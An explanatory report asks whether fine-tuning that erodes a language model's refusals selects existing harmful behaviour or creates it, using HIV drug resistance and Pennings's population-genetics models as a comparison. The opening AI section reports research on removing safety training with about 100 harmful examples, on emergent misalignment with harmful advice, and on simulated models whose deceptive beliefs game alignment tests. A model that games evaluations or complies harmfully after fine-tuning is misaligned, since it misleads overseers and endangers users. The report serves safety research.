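# Does fine-tuning select harmful behaviour a language model already had? A comparison with drug resistance in HIV

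## The question and the terms it needs

Large language models are programs that produce text, and the companies that offer them as assistants train them to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help building a weapon. Users often fine-tune such a model, which means training it a little further on their own data so that it does better at a particular job. A well-documented side effect of fine-tuning is that the model often refuses fewer harmful requests than it did before. Nobody has settled whether the model could give the harmful answers all along or learned to give them during fine-tuning.

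The side effect is surprising because so little training can cause it. Safety training uses "thousands or millions" of examples, according to *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023), but 100 or fewer harmful examples largely undid it in two leading models of the time, Meta's Llama-2 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Harmless everyday training data also weakened refusals, but less. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) treats the damage as a known effect of a routine procedure. However, it doesn't happen every time. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), fine-tuning on 400 harmless conversations removed the safety that an experimental training method had given to Llama 3 8B, another Meta model. Meta's own version of that model, which had conventional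 refusal training, kept refusing after the same fine-tuning.

The puzzle has two possible answers: selection, in which the harmful behaviour already existed at low frequency and fine-tuning made it common, and creation, in which the behaviour was absent and fine-tuning built it. The selection answer is stated most plainly in discussions of a related phenomenon, emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad answer starts misbehaving broadly. A blog essay, *Emergent Misalignment*, says that such misbehaviour "is not something finetuning creates". A forum post, *Emergent Misalignment & Realignment*, reports that the predominant explanation is that the model already contains many personas, coherent characters it can play, and that training determines which one it plays. Neither piece is about refusals, and a popular explanation of emergent misalignment may not apply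 to them.

Another case falls in between. Qi and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on harmless data might make a model harmful because of a tension between being helpful and being harmless, or because of "catastrophic forgetting", the tendency of new training to overwrite the effects of old training. If forgetting weakens refusal and older habits reappear, the harmful behaviour existed beforehand, as it does in selection, but nothing favoured it over other behaviours.

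Whether fine-tuning selects harmful behaviour or creates it affects how developers can predict and prevent that behaviour. Under selection, a developer could ask the original model the same harmful questions thousands of times, count the rare harmful answers, and estimate from that count how easily fine-tuning would bring them out. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* makes a related case about training by reward, where the model's initial state affects the result, partly through "rich-get-richer" dynamics. Under creation, even thousands of questions to the original model would not help much, and the developer would have to base the forecast on the new data and the training method. To prevent harmful answers, a developer who believes in selection will try to make them rarer before release or reduce whatever advantage fine-tuning gives them, while one who believes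 in creation will restrict what goes into the later training.

### How a language model is made and sampled

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. A token is a word or a piece of one. To write an answer, the program running the model draws a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Because each token is drawn at random, the same prompt can lead to many different answers, some common and some very rare.

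The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are billions of adjustable numbers. Developers first set these weights by training the model only to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any kind of document but has not yet been trained to behave as an assistant or to refuse requests. Further training produces a safety-trained model. Meta trained the version of Llama-2 that Qi and colleagues studied on example conversations and, over several rounds, on human judgements of the model's answers.

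Fine-tuning comes in two main forms. In supervised fine-tuning, somebody supplies prompts together with the answers the model should give. Write θ for the current weights and Δθ for the change that training makes to them. The procedure looks for the Δθ that minimises the sum, over all the examples, of

−log p(answer | prompt; θ + Δθ),

which amounts to making the supplied answers as probable as possible. Nothing in that sum mentions refusals. If the examples are recipes and the model afterwards refuses less, it is because the same weights serve every prompt, and a change that suits recipes has altered the answers to requests that have nothing to do with cooking.

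In reinforcement learning, the model produces several answers of its own to each prompt, a grader scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. In one experiment with this method, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, drew eight answers per question. Only behaviour that the model already produces can be scored, which makes reinforcement learning look much more like natural selection than supervised fine-tuning does.

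Prevalence, the share of a model's sampled answers that show some behaviour, is easy to misjudge from a few samples. If a safety-trained model complies with a harmful request once in a thousand samples, a test that draws ten will find only refusals 99 times out of 100. Many tests draw only one. Qi and colleagues set the "temperature", which controls the randomness of sampling, to zero, so that the model always produced the most probable token. This is a sensible way to get repeatable scores, but it hides nearly all rare behaviour. A score of zero harmful answers before fine-tuning is therefore compatible with both selection and creation. In this report, a latent variant is a behaviour that a model can produce but shows rarely, or only under some conditions.

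### Knowledge, disposition and refusal

People who call a model "dangerous" tend to conflate properties that can occur separately. Knowledge here means the ability to produce harmful content that would work. Disposition is a tendency to help cause harm, whether or not anyone has asked for it. Refusal is declining a recognisably harmful request. Harmful compliance is answering such a request, and a model can comply but give a useless answer because it lacks the knowledge.

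Harmless fine-tuning can wear down a model's refusals, but in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) it did not give models knowledge they had never acquired. *Deep Ignorance* filtered material relevant to biological threats out of the text used to train base models, then tested the models with questions that stand in for such knowledge. Fine-tuning the filtered models on harmless Wikipedia text did not change their scores.

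A model can also refuse harmful requests and still have a harmful disposition. Quanta Magazine (2025) describes a test by the researchers Jan Betley and Anna Sztyber-Betley of a model fine-tuned on insecure code. The model refused to give them a napalm recipe, so a test that counted only refusals would have passed it. But when they asked innocuous questions, such as what to do when bored, its answers included taking expired medication and killing one's husband.

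After Qi and colleagues fine-tuned models on a hundred examples, the models complied with harmful requests unlike those examples, in a test set covering 11 categories of prohibited use. A hundred examples could not have supplied all the knowledge needed to answer such requests, so most of that knowledge must have come from earlier training. Selection and creation therefore remain rival explanations only for refusal and disposition. Knowledge in a base model does not prove that the model was already disposed to comply, because it can contain the facts without any settled tendency to provide them on request.

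### A virus population in one patient

HIV, the virus that causes AIDS, exists in a patient as a huge population of slightly different particles. To reproduce, a particle enters a cell and copies its genome, almost 10,000 genetic letters long, from RNA into DNA. This copying often introduces errors, and Perelson and Ribeiro (2013), in *Modeling the within-host dynamics of HIV infection*, put the chance that a copy contains a substituted letter at about 20%. The virus infects roughly 100 million cells a day in a chronically ill patient, so every possible single-letter change (a mutation) can arise somewhere in the body daily. Most mutations slow the virus down, according to *In vivo mutation rates and the landscape of fitness costs of HIV-1*, while some make no difference and a few help it.

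A virus's fitness is the average number of offspring that one particle leaves. The population grows when fitness is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1. *Standing Genetic Variation and the Evolution of Drug Resistance in HIV* (Pennings, 2012) uses a model in which some fitness values are assumed and others are fitted to patient data. Without drugs, in a population with room to grow, the original virus has a fitness of 1.62 and a resistant one 1.54. During treatment with three drugs, the original drops to 0.5 and the resistant virus to 1.017. Treatment lowers the fitness of both, but the resistant virus now has a selective advantage because the original is dying out. Its fitness is still so close to 1 that most single resistant particles will leave no lasting line of descent.

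Biologists say that drug resistance came from standing variation if at least one copy of the resistant virus was present when treatment began, and from a new mutation if the first copy arose afterwards. The distinction depends only on when treatment began, so a variant that counts as pre-existing may be no more than a day old, as Pennings points out.

The disadvantage of resistance, the gap between 1.62 and 1.54, has a physical cause. Drugs attack parts that the virus needs, and a change that keeps the drug from working often makes the part work less well. The mutation M184V, for example, swaps a single building block in reverse transcriptase, the enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, at a place essential to the enzyme's action. Mimtsoudis, Tsachouridou and colleagues (2024), in *Treatment Management Challenges in Naïve and Experienced HIV-1-Infected Individuals*, report that it causes more than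 100-fold resistance to the drug lamivudine and reduces replication by about 10%. *Predominance of positive epistasis among drug resistance-associated mutations in HIV-1 protease* measured thousands of mutants of another viral enzyme and found that most resistance-associated mutations also harmed replication.

Still, a resistance mutation's effect on the virus depends on the rest of the genome. Breitschwerdt, Grandel and colleagues (2025), in *Consensus Sequences for Gag and Pol*, put ten resistance mutations one at a time into a standard laboratory strain, and nine lowered infection of cells, by 9% to 77%. They then repeated the experiment in an artificial strain, with two genes rebuilt to match the most typical sequence among many isolates. In that strain, two of the nine, including M184V, raised infection instead.

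Resistance mutations usually put the virus at a disadvantage in an untreated patient. *Optimal Antiviral Switching to Minimize Resistance Risk in HIV Therapy* explains that the original virus dominates because it is the fittest in that environment and the variants compete for the same cells. When a patient on failing treatment stops the drugs, virus without the resistance mutation returns quickly. This is called reversion, and it is a useful sign that the original type never went away.

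### HIV as a test of the idea

In the comparison, fine-tuning corresponds to the drug, refusal to the original virus, and harmful compliance to the resistant variant. Its purpose is to test the selection answer. If refusals disappear by selection, their loss should measurably resemble resistance from standing variation. Where it doesn't, the selection answer may be wrong, or at least needs restating. HIV is useful here because researchers have quantified both sources of resistance. Pennings estimates that standing variation leads to resistance in about 6% of patients who start three-drug therapy, and finds that the kind of treatment can change both the size of the virus population and the fitness of the resistant virus.

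As of December 2026, no published work appears to make this comparison for refusals. Related studies differ mainly in what they treat as the population. In *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (2026), the population consists of whole models, trained generation after generation on one another's output. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) also simulates generations of models. Each model holds a set of beliefs, and the models that do well on an alignment test reproduce. When a cluster of deceptive beliefs (good for the test score, bad in use) made up a tenth of the starting pool, deceptive beliefs ended up as about 32% of the total. This is a very pure case of selection among existing variants, but it concerns which models people keep, whereas fine-tuning changes a single model.

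Soubki and colleagues come closest, because their population is the set of answers that one model can give. They describe reinforcement learning with the Price equation, which George Price devised in 1970 to track how the average of a trait changes under natural selection. For a trait that anyone can read off the answer itself, it reduces to

ΔT = Cov(ω, s).

Here s is how strongly an answer shows the trait, T is the average of s over the model's answers, and ω is the answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. The trait becomes more common if the answers that show it have a higher ω than average, even when the reward doesn't depend on the trait. In a toy model with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each, traits that were only correlated with good answers became more common, while a trait that no answer showed could not change.

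That last result seems to support selection because Soubki and colleagues assume from the start that training never gives probability to an answer that had none. In a real language model this assumption rules out almost nothing, since practically every string of tokens has some probability, however tiny. Taken literally, it would make every change in behaviour a case of selection, including a rise from one answer in a trillion to nine in ten. The problem does not arise with HIV, because virus particles come in whole numbers, and on the day treatment starts a patient either carries a resistant one or does not.

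## How existing variants and new mutations produce HIV resistance

Whether a patient develops resistance depends only partly on whether they carry a resistant particle when treatment starts. The particle may die without infecting another cell, and a patient who starts with none may produce one six months later. Pennings's 2012 model gives a probability for each of these events.

Pennings models the virus in one patient as a single, well-mixed population of two types, the original and a resistant one, with one mutation turning the first into the second. Because the virus in patients whose three-drug treatment fails often resists only one of the drugs, Pennings assumes that a single mutation can lift fitness above 1 while the other two drugs still work. Evolutionary biologists have commonly supposed that such treatment works because the virus would need several mutations at once to escape.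 The model excludes resistant virus caught from another person and ends at establishment, the point at which resistant virus is numerous enough that it will probably take over unless treatment stops or changes.

### How common resistance is before treatment

In an untreated patient, copying errors keep producing resistant virus, and competition with the fitter original keeps removing it. The mutation rate, μ, is the chance per particle and per generation that original virus becomes resistant. Pennings assumes a rate of 10⁻⁵ for each specific letter change and that any of five different changes gives resistance to a typical drug combination, so μ is 5 × 10⁻⁵, or one in 20,000. C is the fraction by which resistant virus leaves fewer offspring than the original when there are no drugs. The fitness values of 1.62 and 1.54 give a C of about 0.05.

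Now let x be the frequency of resistant virus. In each generation mutation adds about μ to x, since nearly all the virus is still original and able to mutate, while selection takes away about C·x. The average frequency stops changing when gain equals loss, which happens at

x = μ/C.

Here that frequency is 0.001, or one particle in a thousand. Population geneticists call this state mutation-selection balance. Costly variants reach it quickly, in about 1/C generations. For HIV that means about 20 generations, or five weeks at the 200 generations a year that Pennings assumes. Resistant variants still build up more slowly than the virus population grows. In Pennings's simulations of a patient who stops taking the drugs, the population regrows to its full size in 14 days, but the risk of resistance on restarting treatment takes 60 days to reach its full value.

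Converting a frequency into a number of copies requires a population size. Pennings sets N, the effective population size before treatment, at 2,000, which gives the average patient two resistant copies. Effective population size is the size of an idealised population in which chance would matter as much as it does in the real one. It can be far smaller than the actual population if a few particles leave most of the descendants, so N can be 2,000 even though HIV infects roughly 100 million cells each day. Published estimates for HIV range from 1,000 to 100,000. A given mutation may well arise somewhere in the body every day and still not matter, because the particle that carries it never infects a cell.

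The number of resistant copies varies widely between patients around the average of two. With N·μ equal to 0.1, a new resistant particle appears in the effective population about once in ten generations. Its descendants persist for a while and then usually die out, so at any given time many patients have no resistant copies and a few have a dozen or more. Pennings estimates that about half of patients carry at least one when treatment starts.

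### The chance that one copy takes hold

The fitness of resistant virus during treatment, F, is 1.017 for three-drug therapy. A resistant particle therefore leaves slightly more than one offspring on average, but most resistant lines still die out because many particles leave none. A Poisson distribution describes counts of events that have many independent chances to happen but seldom happen on any one of them. If the number of offspring follows this distribution, a particle with an F of 1.017 has a 36% chance of leaving no offspring, and any offspring it does leave each have the same 36% chance.

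Pennings (2007), in *Models of adaptation and speciation*, a doctoral thesis, shows how to calculate the eventual outcome in a simpler case. A mutant has two offspring with probability 0.55 and none with probability 0.45, so it averages 1.1. Let L be the chance that its line eventually dies out. Either the mutant has no offspring, or it has two and both of their lines die out, which gives

L = 0.45 + 0.55·L².

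The solution below 1 is L = 0.82, so the establishment probability, P = 1 − L, is 0.18. A mutant with a 10% advantage therefore disappears more than four times in five. Charlesworth (2022), in *Fisher's historic 1922 paper On the dominance ratio*, credits R. A. Fisher with bringing this kind of calculation into genetics and J. B. S. Haldane with finding the chance of ultimate loss. The French mathematician I. J. Bienaymé had found the same result in 1845 while studying how family names die out.

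For Poisson offspring the argument is the same. A particle with k offspring loses its whole line with probability L^k, and averaging this over the Poisson distribution gives L = e^(−F(1−L)), or, in terms of P,

1 − P = e^(−F·P).

Taking logarithms and expanding for small P turns this into

F = −ln(1 − P)/P = 1 + P/2 + P²/3 + …

If P is small, the terms after P/2 hardly matter, and dropping them leaves Haldane's approximation:

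P ≈ 2(F − 1).

For three-drug therapy, P comes to 0.034, close to the exact value of 0.033. A single resistant particle therefore fails about 97 times in 100, even though the drugs favour it.

The F in this formula is the resistant virus's own fitness. Most of population genetics would instead use its advantage over the original virus, because the two types would be competing for the same cells. During treatment, however, the original is dying out and leaves plenty of cells free, so its fitness has little effect on whether the resistant type survives. An extra drug that harms both types equally therefore makes resistance less likely, even though it gives the original no relative benefit. If such a drug lowered F from 1.017 to 1.01, P would drop from 3.4% to 2%.

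P also depends on how unevenly particles reproduce. *Haldane's formula in Cannings models* gives the general approximation as twice the advantage divided by the variance in offspring number. The thesis illustrates this with three mutants that all average 1.1 offspring. The mutant that has either none or two establishes with probability 0.18, compared with 0.10 for none or three and 0.06 for none or four. The HIV model sets the variance to 1 and accounts for the unevenness through the effective population size. That is legitimate, but it means that the 3.4% applies to a copy within the effective population of 2,000. Pennings warns that a resistant particle picked at random from a patient's blood may have a much lower chance, so applying the 3.4% to a count of resistant particles in the blood would overestimate the risk.

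### Several copies at once

Let B be the number of resistant copies present when treatment starts. Each dies out with probability 1 − P. If their fates are independent, the chance that every one of them dies out is (1 − P) multiplied by itself B times. Resistance arises from standing variation whenever that doesn't happen, so its probability is

1 − (1 − P)^B.

With P at 0.034, one copy gives 3.4%, two give 6.7%, 20 give 50% and 100 give 97%.

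The independence assumption is reasonable while resistant copies are rare and don't compete for cells. It is also standard, and *Evolutionary rescue of bacterial populations by heterozygosity on multicopy plasmids* relies on it for bacteria. But some chance events affect all the copies together. If a patient forgets the pills for a week, for example, every resistant particle's chance of survival changes. In the extreme case, where all copies survive or die out together, the risk with 20 copies would be the same as with one, 3.4% instead of 50%.

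B is usually unknown for a particular patient. Using the average of two copies gives a risk of 6.7%, which overestimates the average risk when B varies between patients. An additional copy makes a difference only if all the others die out, so each one adds less risk than the one before. The curve of risk against B is therefore concave, and variation between patients makes the average risk lower than the risk at the average B. Suppose nine patients have no resistant virus and a tenth has 20 copies. They average two copies each, but the nine have no risk from standing variation and the tenth has a risk of 50%, so the average risk is 5%.

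Hermisson and Pennings (2005), in *Soft sweeps*, derived an average over the whole range of copy numbers that mutation, selection and chance would produce. Their derivation, which Pennings's thesis reprints, combines two ingredients. In the symbols of the HIV model, the first is how often a population contains k copies, which is roughly proportional to

k^(2μN − 1) · e^(−2Ck).

With 2μN equal to 0.2, this puts most patients at or near zero and leaves a long tail with many copies. The second ingredient is the chance that all k copies die out, which is close to e^(−2(F−1)k) when P is small. Averaging the second over the first and subtracting the result from 1 gives the probability of resistance from standing variation when B is unknown:

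1 − (1 + (F − 1)/C)^(−2μN).

For three-drug therapy, the term in brackets is 1 + 0.017/0.05, or 1.34, and the exponent is −0.2. This gives 5.7%, a percentage point below the figure for a patient with exactly two copies.

F − 1 and C appear in this formula only as the ratio of F − 1 to C. Doubling both a mutation's advantage during treatment and its disadvantage beforehand therefore leaves its chance of causing resistance unchanged, because the mutation starts out half as common but each copy is twice as likely to survive and spread.

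### Mutations that arise during treatment

If no existing copy takes hold, resistance has to come from somewhere else. Write N_ART for the effective population size during treatment (ART stands for antiretroviral therapy) and G for the number of generations in a year. Pennings estimates N_ART at 108, about an eighteenth of the size before treatment. A year then brings G·N_ART·μ new resistant particles, which comes to 1.08, and each establishes with probability P. The expected number of successes in a year is therefore 0.037. Successes are rare and independent, so their number follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of at least one is

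1 − exp(−G·N_ART·μ·P),

or 3.6% a year.

This formula supposes that the virus goes on copying itself during treatment. When Pennings wrote, researchers were still debating whether it does. The virus that remains might instead come entirely from latently infected cells, which harbour the virus in a dormant form and now and then become active. If this reservoir has the same make-up as the population before treatment, a fraction μ/C of the reactivated cells contain resistant virus. With N_LAT cells becoming active per generation, the yearly probability is

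1 − exp(−G·N_LAT·μ·P/C).

Setting N_LAT to 5 gives 3.3% a year. Five reactivated cells can contribute nearly as much resistance as 108 replicating ones because a cell from the reservoir is resistant with probability μ/C, which is 20 times the probability μ for a new copy of the virus. Reactivation and replication may happen at the same time.

Resistant virus reactivated from the reservoir could be classed under either source. Pennings counts it under new mutations because it appears during treatment. But the resistant genome was already in a cell when treatment began, so by the usual definition it is standing variation. The yearly 3.6% is therefore best read as the rate of late resistance, an unknown part of which may come from mutations that predate treatment.

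| Symbol | Meaning | Value for three-drug therapy |
|---|---|---|
| μ | Mutation rate to resistance, per particle and generation | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| C | Relative cost of resistance without drugs | 0.05 |
| N | Effective population size before treatment | 2,000 |
| B | Resistant copies when treatment starts | 2 on average |
| F | Fitness of resistant virus during treatment | 1.017 |
| P | Establishment probability of one copy | 0.034 |
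| G | Generations per year | 200 |
| N_ART | Effective population size during treatment | 108 |
| N_LAT | Latently infected cells reactivated per generation | 5 |

Pennings took rough values of μ, C, N and G from earlier literature, then chose F and N_ART to make the formulas match the rates of resistance observed in patients, so the results of 5.7% and 3.6% are not independent predictions. Other combinations of values would fit equally well. If C, the loss of fitness that resistance causes without drugs, were 10% instead of 5%, F − 1 would have to be about twice as large to give the same risk at the start, and treatment would have to shrink the population 37-fold instead of 18-fold to keep the later risk at its observed level. If C were 1%, a fourfold reduction would be enough.

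These reductions are all much smaller than the fall in the amount of virus in the blood, which can be a thousandfold or more. Pennings offers two possible reasons. Patients in whom the drugs work badly, or who don't take them, may raise the average, and effective population size may not fall in proportion to the amount of virus. The model's division of risk between existing variants and new mutations is better supported than its population sizes, because it comes almost directly from the patient data.

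### Where the approximation fails

Haldane's approximation works only when F is close to 1. Doctors have given the drug nevirapine on its own, as a single dose during labour, to protect the baby from infection. Pennings estimates that resistant virus has a fitness (F) of 1.54 with this treatment. The approximation then gives a P of 1.08, but a probability cannot exceed 1.

We can fix this by returning to the equation for L. Bürger (2026), in *Bounds for survival probabilities in supercritical Galton-Watson processes*, states that when each individual reproduces independently, the extinction probability is the only solution to this equation between 0 and 1. For Poisson offspring, this means solving 1 − P = e^(−1.54·P), which has no simple closed solution and, as Pennings points out for large values of F, must be solved numerically. This gives P ≈ 0.61, so a single resistant particle succeeds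 about 61% of the time under nevirapine alone, compared with 3 or 4% under three drugs.

The formula for unknown B uses the same approximation but is still fairly accurate. With an F of 1.54 it gives 39%, and replacing 2(F − 1) in the derivation with the exact term, −ln(1 − P), only changes the result to about 37%. Ignoring the differences between patients would cause a much larger error. If every patient had two copies, a P of 0.61 would give a risk of 85%, more than twice the correct average. A high P makes no difference in a patient who has no resistant virus to begin with, so once each copy is likely to succeed, the share of patients who carry any copies limits resistance from standing variation.

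### When existing variants outweigh new ones

Existing variants have one chance to cause resistance, at the start of treatment, while new mutations get another chance in every generation. New mutations must therefore catch up eventually. Hermisson and Pennings measure the value of standing variation by asking how long a population without any would have to wait until new mutations gave it the same chance of adapting. Allowing for the drop in population size, the waiting time in the HIV model is

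(N/N_ART) · ln(1 + (F − 1)/C) / (F − 1) generations.

For three-drug therapy this comes to 319 generations, or 1.6 years, which is close to Pennings's estimate that existing variants and new mutations are equally important after about a year and a half. The mutation rate cancels out of the expression, so a virus that mutated twice as fast would have more resistant copies at the start and more new ones later, but the waiting time would be the same.

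Most of those 319 generations are due to the shrinking population. If the virus kept its original numbers during treatment, new mutations would match the contribution of existing variants after only 17 generations, about a month. The drugs kill off the original virus, which is the source of new mutations, but leave the existing resistant copies able to grow. Hermisson and Pennings find more generally that in a population of constant size, new mutations match the contribution of existing variants before an existing variant has finished spreading. They find that existing variants contribute more for a long time only if the population falls sharply.

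The share of resistance that comes from standing variation therefore depends on when somebody looks. If S is the probability of resistance from standing variation and M the probability that new mutations would have produced it by a given time, the share is

S / (S + (1 − S)·M).

After one year of three-drug therapy it is 63%, and after three years it is 37%. Some resistant populations descend from both an old copy and a new one, and Hermisson and Pennings count these mixed cases as standing variation.

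Hermisson and Pennings identify two situations in which adaptation seen at a fixed time after conditions change is more likely to come from existing variants. The first is when the variant has only a weak advantage. A single new copy nearly always dies out, so the variant rarely succeeds unless it was already fairly common, which is possible only if it was just slightly harmful before the change. The second is when the advantage and the mutation rate are both high. Either source is then likely to succeed, but existing variants can start spreading at once. New mutations matter most when resistance was so harmful before the change, or mutation so rare, that the population usually contained no resistant copies when conditions changed.

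HIV on three-drug therapy doesn't fit neatly into either situation that favours existing variants. Resistant mutants have only a weak advantage during treatment, and their disadvantage before it is about three times as large. Existing variants still produce more resistance than new mutations for the first year and a half, mainly because treatment cuts off the supply of new mutants. A single dose of nevirapine is closer to the second situation, because the mutants' advantage is more than ten times their earlier disadvantage. The drug also acts for only a few generations, which leaves very little time for new mutations, and Pennings concludes that most or all of the resistance seen afterwards probably existed before the dose.

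All of these results assume that the population had reached mutation-selection balance before conditions changed. If it had not, it could have far more or far fewer resistant copies than μ/C implies, depending on its history. According to the reprinted paper, the conclusions could then change.

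## How biologists tell an existing variant from a new one

A doctor who finds resistant virus six months into treatment cannot tell from the virus whether it was there before treatment began. Testing the patient beforehand helps only if the test can find very rare variants. Biologists have therefore relied mostly on indirect evidence, such as when resistance appears and how much the outcome varies between populations given the same treatment. Bacteriologists in the 1940s faced an even harder problem, because they could test bacteria for resistance only by exposing them to the agent they might resist.

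### The fluctuation test

When a virus attacks a culture of bacteria, the liquid clears as the bacteria die. Hours or days later, it often turns cloudy again as bacteria that resist the virus multiply. Luria and Delbrück compared two explanations in *Mutations of Bacteria from Virus Sensitivity to Virus Resistance* (1943). Either some bacteria had mutated before they were exposed to the virus, or every bacterium had the same small chance of surviving an attack and becoming immune as a result. Retesting the survivors could not show which explanation was right, because their offspring would be resistant in either case.

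Luria first tried to measure whether the proportion of resistant bacteria rose as a culture grew, but the results varied widely from one culture to the next, and this variation turned out to be the evidence. Luria and Delbrück grew many cultures in parallel, starting each with only 50 to 500 bacteria so that it was very unlikely to contain a resistant one. They let the cultures grow to hundreds of millions of bacteria or more, spread samples or whole cultures on plates covered with virus, and counted the colonies that survived.

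If exposure causes resistance, each bacterium has the same tiny chance of becoming resistant, independent of the others. The number of resistant bacteria then follows a Poisson distribution, in which the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) equals the mean. If a mutation occurs before exposure, the mutant passes its resistance to its descendants, so the number of resistant bacteria depends heavily on when the mutation occurred.

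Robert Robbins, in the introduction to a 2001 reprint of the paper, gives an example with 64 bacteria, 12 of them resistant, divided into eight groups of eight. The mean is 1.5 resistant bacteria per group. After thorough mixing, the variance is usually close to 1.5 as well. But if relatives are grouped together, so that one group has eight resistant bacteria, another has four and the other six have none, the variance rises to 7.75 while the mean stays at 1.5.

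The same effect grows with every generation. Let m be the average number of mutations in the last generation before exposure. A culture k generations earlier was smaller by a factor of 2^k, so it produced only m/2^k mutations, but each of those has left 2^k descendants. That generation therefore adds

2^k · m/2^k = m

to the mean number of resistant bacteria and

(2^k)² · m/2^k = 2^k·m

to the variance. Over ten generations with m at 0.1, the mean is 1 and the variance is about 102, whereas resistance caused by exposure would give a variance of 1. Half of the 102 comes from mutations in the very first generation, which happen in only one culture in about 5,000. An experiment with a few dozen cultures will usually miss them, so Luria and Delbrück worked out a lower variance to expect from a limited number of cultures.

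They first checked that the counting method was reliable. Ten samples from a single culture had a mean of 16.7 resistant colonies and a variance of 15. Separate cultures varied far more. In one experiment with 20 of them, 11 samples contained no resistant bacteria and one contained 107, with a mean of 11.4 and a variance of 694. In another, they plated the whole of 87 small cultures and found no resistant bacteria in 29 cultures and more than 200 in four, with a mean of 28.6 and a variance of 6,431. If exposure had caused the resistance, a culture with none would have been almost impossible at that mean. Under a Poisson distribution, a third of cultures having no mutation implies an average of 1.1 mutations per culture. Roughly one mutation per culture had therefore produced an average of nearly 29 resistant bacteria.

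In nearly every experiment, the variance was even larger than the mutation theory predicted, perhaps because bacteria mutate more often while they are growing fast. Luria and Delbrück limited their conclusion to the bacterium and virus they had used, which Greenspan and Kukan (2024) call wise in *Historical Highlight*. About half of bacteria have CRISPR-Cas, an immune system that lets them acquire resistance through exposure to a virus, and the strain in the experiment happened to lack a working one. With a different strain, the results could have been much less clear.

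A large variance rules out exposure as the only cause of resistance, but it doesn't show that exposure caused none of it. If some mutations arise before exposure and others because of it, a few early mutants will still dominate the variance. Biologists now combine the test with other evidence. For example, *Gene amplification mutations originate prior to selective stress in Acinetobacter baylyi* used the test as a third method to check whether starvation had induced a set of mutations, after two other methods had indicated that the mutations arose before starvation.

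### The first year of HIV treatment

HIV patients resemble parallel cultures, since each carries a separate virus population exposed to the same drugs. But patients also differ in their immune systems and in how reliably they take their pills, so variation between them is hard to interpret. Timing is more useful for telling whether a variant existed before treatment.

Pennings used data that Margot and colleagues had collected from patients starting three-drug therapy. In the first year, 9.5% of the patients developed detectable resistance. In the second and third years, 3.7% a year of those still without resistance developed it. New mutations should cause resistance at roughly the same rate in every year of steady treatment, so Pennings attributed the first-year excess of 5.8 percentage points to standing variation. The true figure may be a little higher, because new mutants take time to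 become common enough to detect and so contribute less to the first year's total. If that delay is three months, standing variation caused resistance in about 7% of patients.

Pennings fitted the model to these rates, so they can't be used to test it. A high first-year rate could also have other causes. If some patients are at much greater risk than others, they will tend to develop resistance early, and the rate among the remaining patients will then fall, even if no resistant virus existed before treatment.

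Li and colleagues, whose study Pennings cites, tested patients for rare resistant variants before treatment, which helps to separate these explanations. Patients with no detected variants developed resistance at a constant rate, whereas we would expect the rate to fall if high-risk patients were dropping out of the group. Patients with detected variants had a higher rate, but only in the first year. Most patients with detected variants still respond well to treatment, as we would expect if a single resistant particle usually leaves no surviving descendants.

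### A single dose of nevirapine

Resistance after a single dose of nevirapine during labour probably comes mostly from existing variants, because the exposure is so short. Pennings combined 23 studies that tested women for resistance six to eight weeks later. The women had received nevirapine alone, nevirapine after a short course of the drug zidovudine during pregnancy, nevirapine with two extra drugs during and after labour, or nevirapine with both the zidovudine course and the two extra drugs.

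| Treatment | Women | Observed resistance | Resistance in the model | How Pennings used the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nevirapine alone | 952 | 39% | 39% | To estimate resistant virus's fitness, 1.54 |
| Zidovudine first | 888 | 22% | 22% | To estimate the population after zidovudine, 1,000 |
| Two extra drugs | 372 | 7.8% | 7.8% | To estimate fitness with the extra drugs, 1.025 |
| Zidovudine first and two extra drugs | 292 | 0% | 4% | To test the model |

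The differences between treatments make sense if the resistant virus existed beforehand. Zidovudine shrinks the virus population before the dose, leaving fewer resistant copies, while the extra drugs make each copy less likely to survive. Pennings estimated the model's three unknown values from the results in the first three rows, so the close match there is not evidence for the model. Only the combined treatment tested the model, and its prediction was wrong. It predicted resistance in 4% of the women, or about 12 of 292, but none had it. If the 4% rate were right, chance alone would almost never produce that result.

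Pennings suggests that these women were unusual. Most of them, 222, came from one trial whose participants had very little virus in their blood. In that trial, even zidovudine followed by nevirapine led to resistance in only 6.4% of women, compared with 22% across all studies. If we choose a population size that fits the 6.4%, the model's prediction for the combined treatment drops to about 1%, or two or three of the 222 women, so finding none would be unremarkable. This makes the model consistent with that trial, but only by fitting another value after the results were known.

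### Stopping and restarting treatment

Trials of planned treatment interruptions, run when many believed that breaks from the drugs might benefit patients, provided a better test. During a break, the virus population regrows and resistant mutants accumulate, and restarting the drugs gives those mutants an advantage. Using values Pennings had already fixed from the other data, the model predicted that longer breaks would carry a greater risk of resistance, up to the risk of starting treatment for the first time.

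Seven trials supported this. After Pennings subtracted the resistance expected from new mutations during treatment, the risk of resistance per interruption rose with the interruption's length and levelled off near 6% after about 37 days. The model matched the height of this plateau, but its simulated risk kept rising until day 60. The trials used different drugs and periods of treatment between breaks, so they give only a rough curve.

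The usual explanation for resistance after a treatment interruption is that some drugs stay in the body longer than others. A patient who stops three drugs at once may spend several days with only one of them still active, which favours virus resistant to that drug. Doctors can avoid this by stopping the longest-lasting drug first or by switching to short-lived drugs before the break. But Fox and colleagues compared these methods with stopping all the drugs at once and found no significant difference in resistance. Interruptions also increased resistance to treatments based on protease inhibitors, a class of drugs that leaves the body quickly. Leftover drugs may contribute to the risk of resistance, but they cannot explain all of it.

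### Hard and soft sweeps

A resistance mutation that spreads leaves a trace in the genes around it, because a virus particle passes on its whole genome and harmless mutations near the resistance mutation spread too. If all the resistant virus descends from one mutant particle, most of the genetic diversity in that region disappears, which biologists call a hard sweep. In a soft sweep, the resistance mutation arose in several particles with different genomes, so more of the diversity survives.

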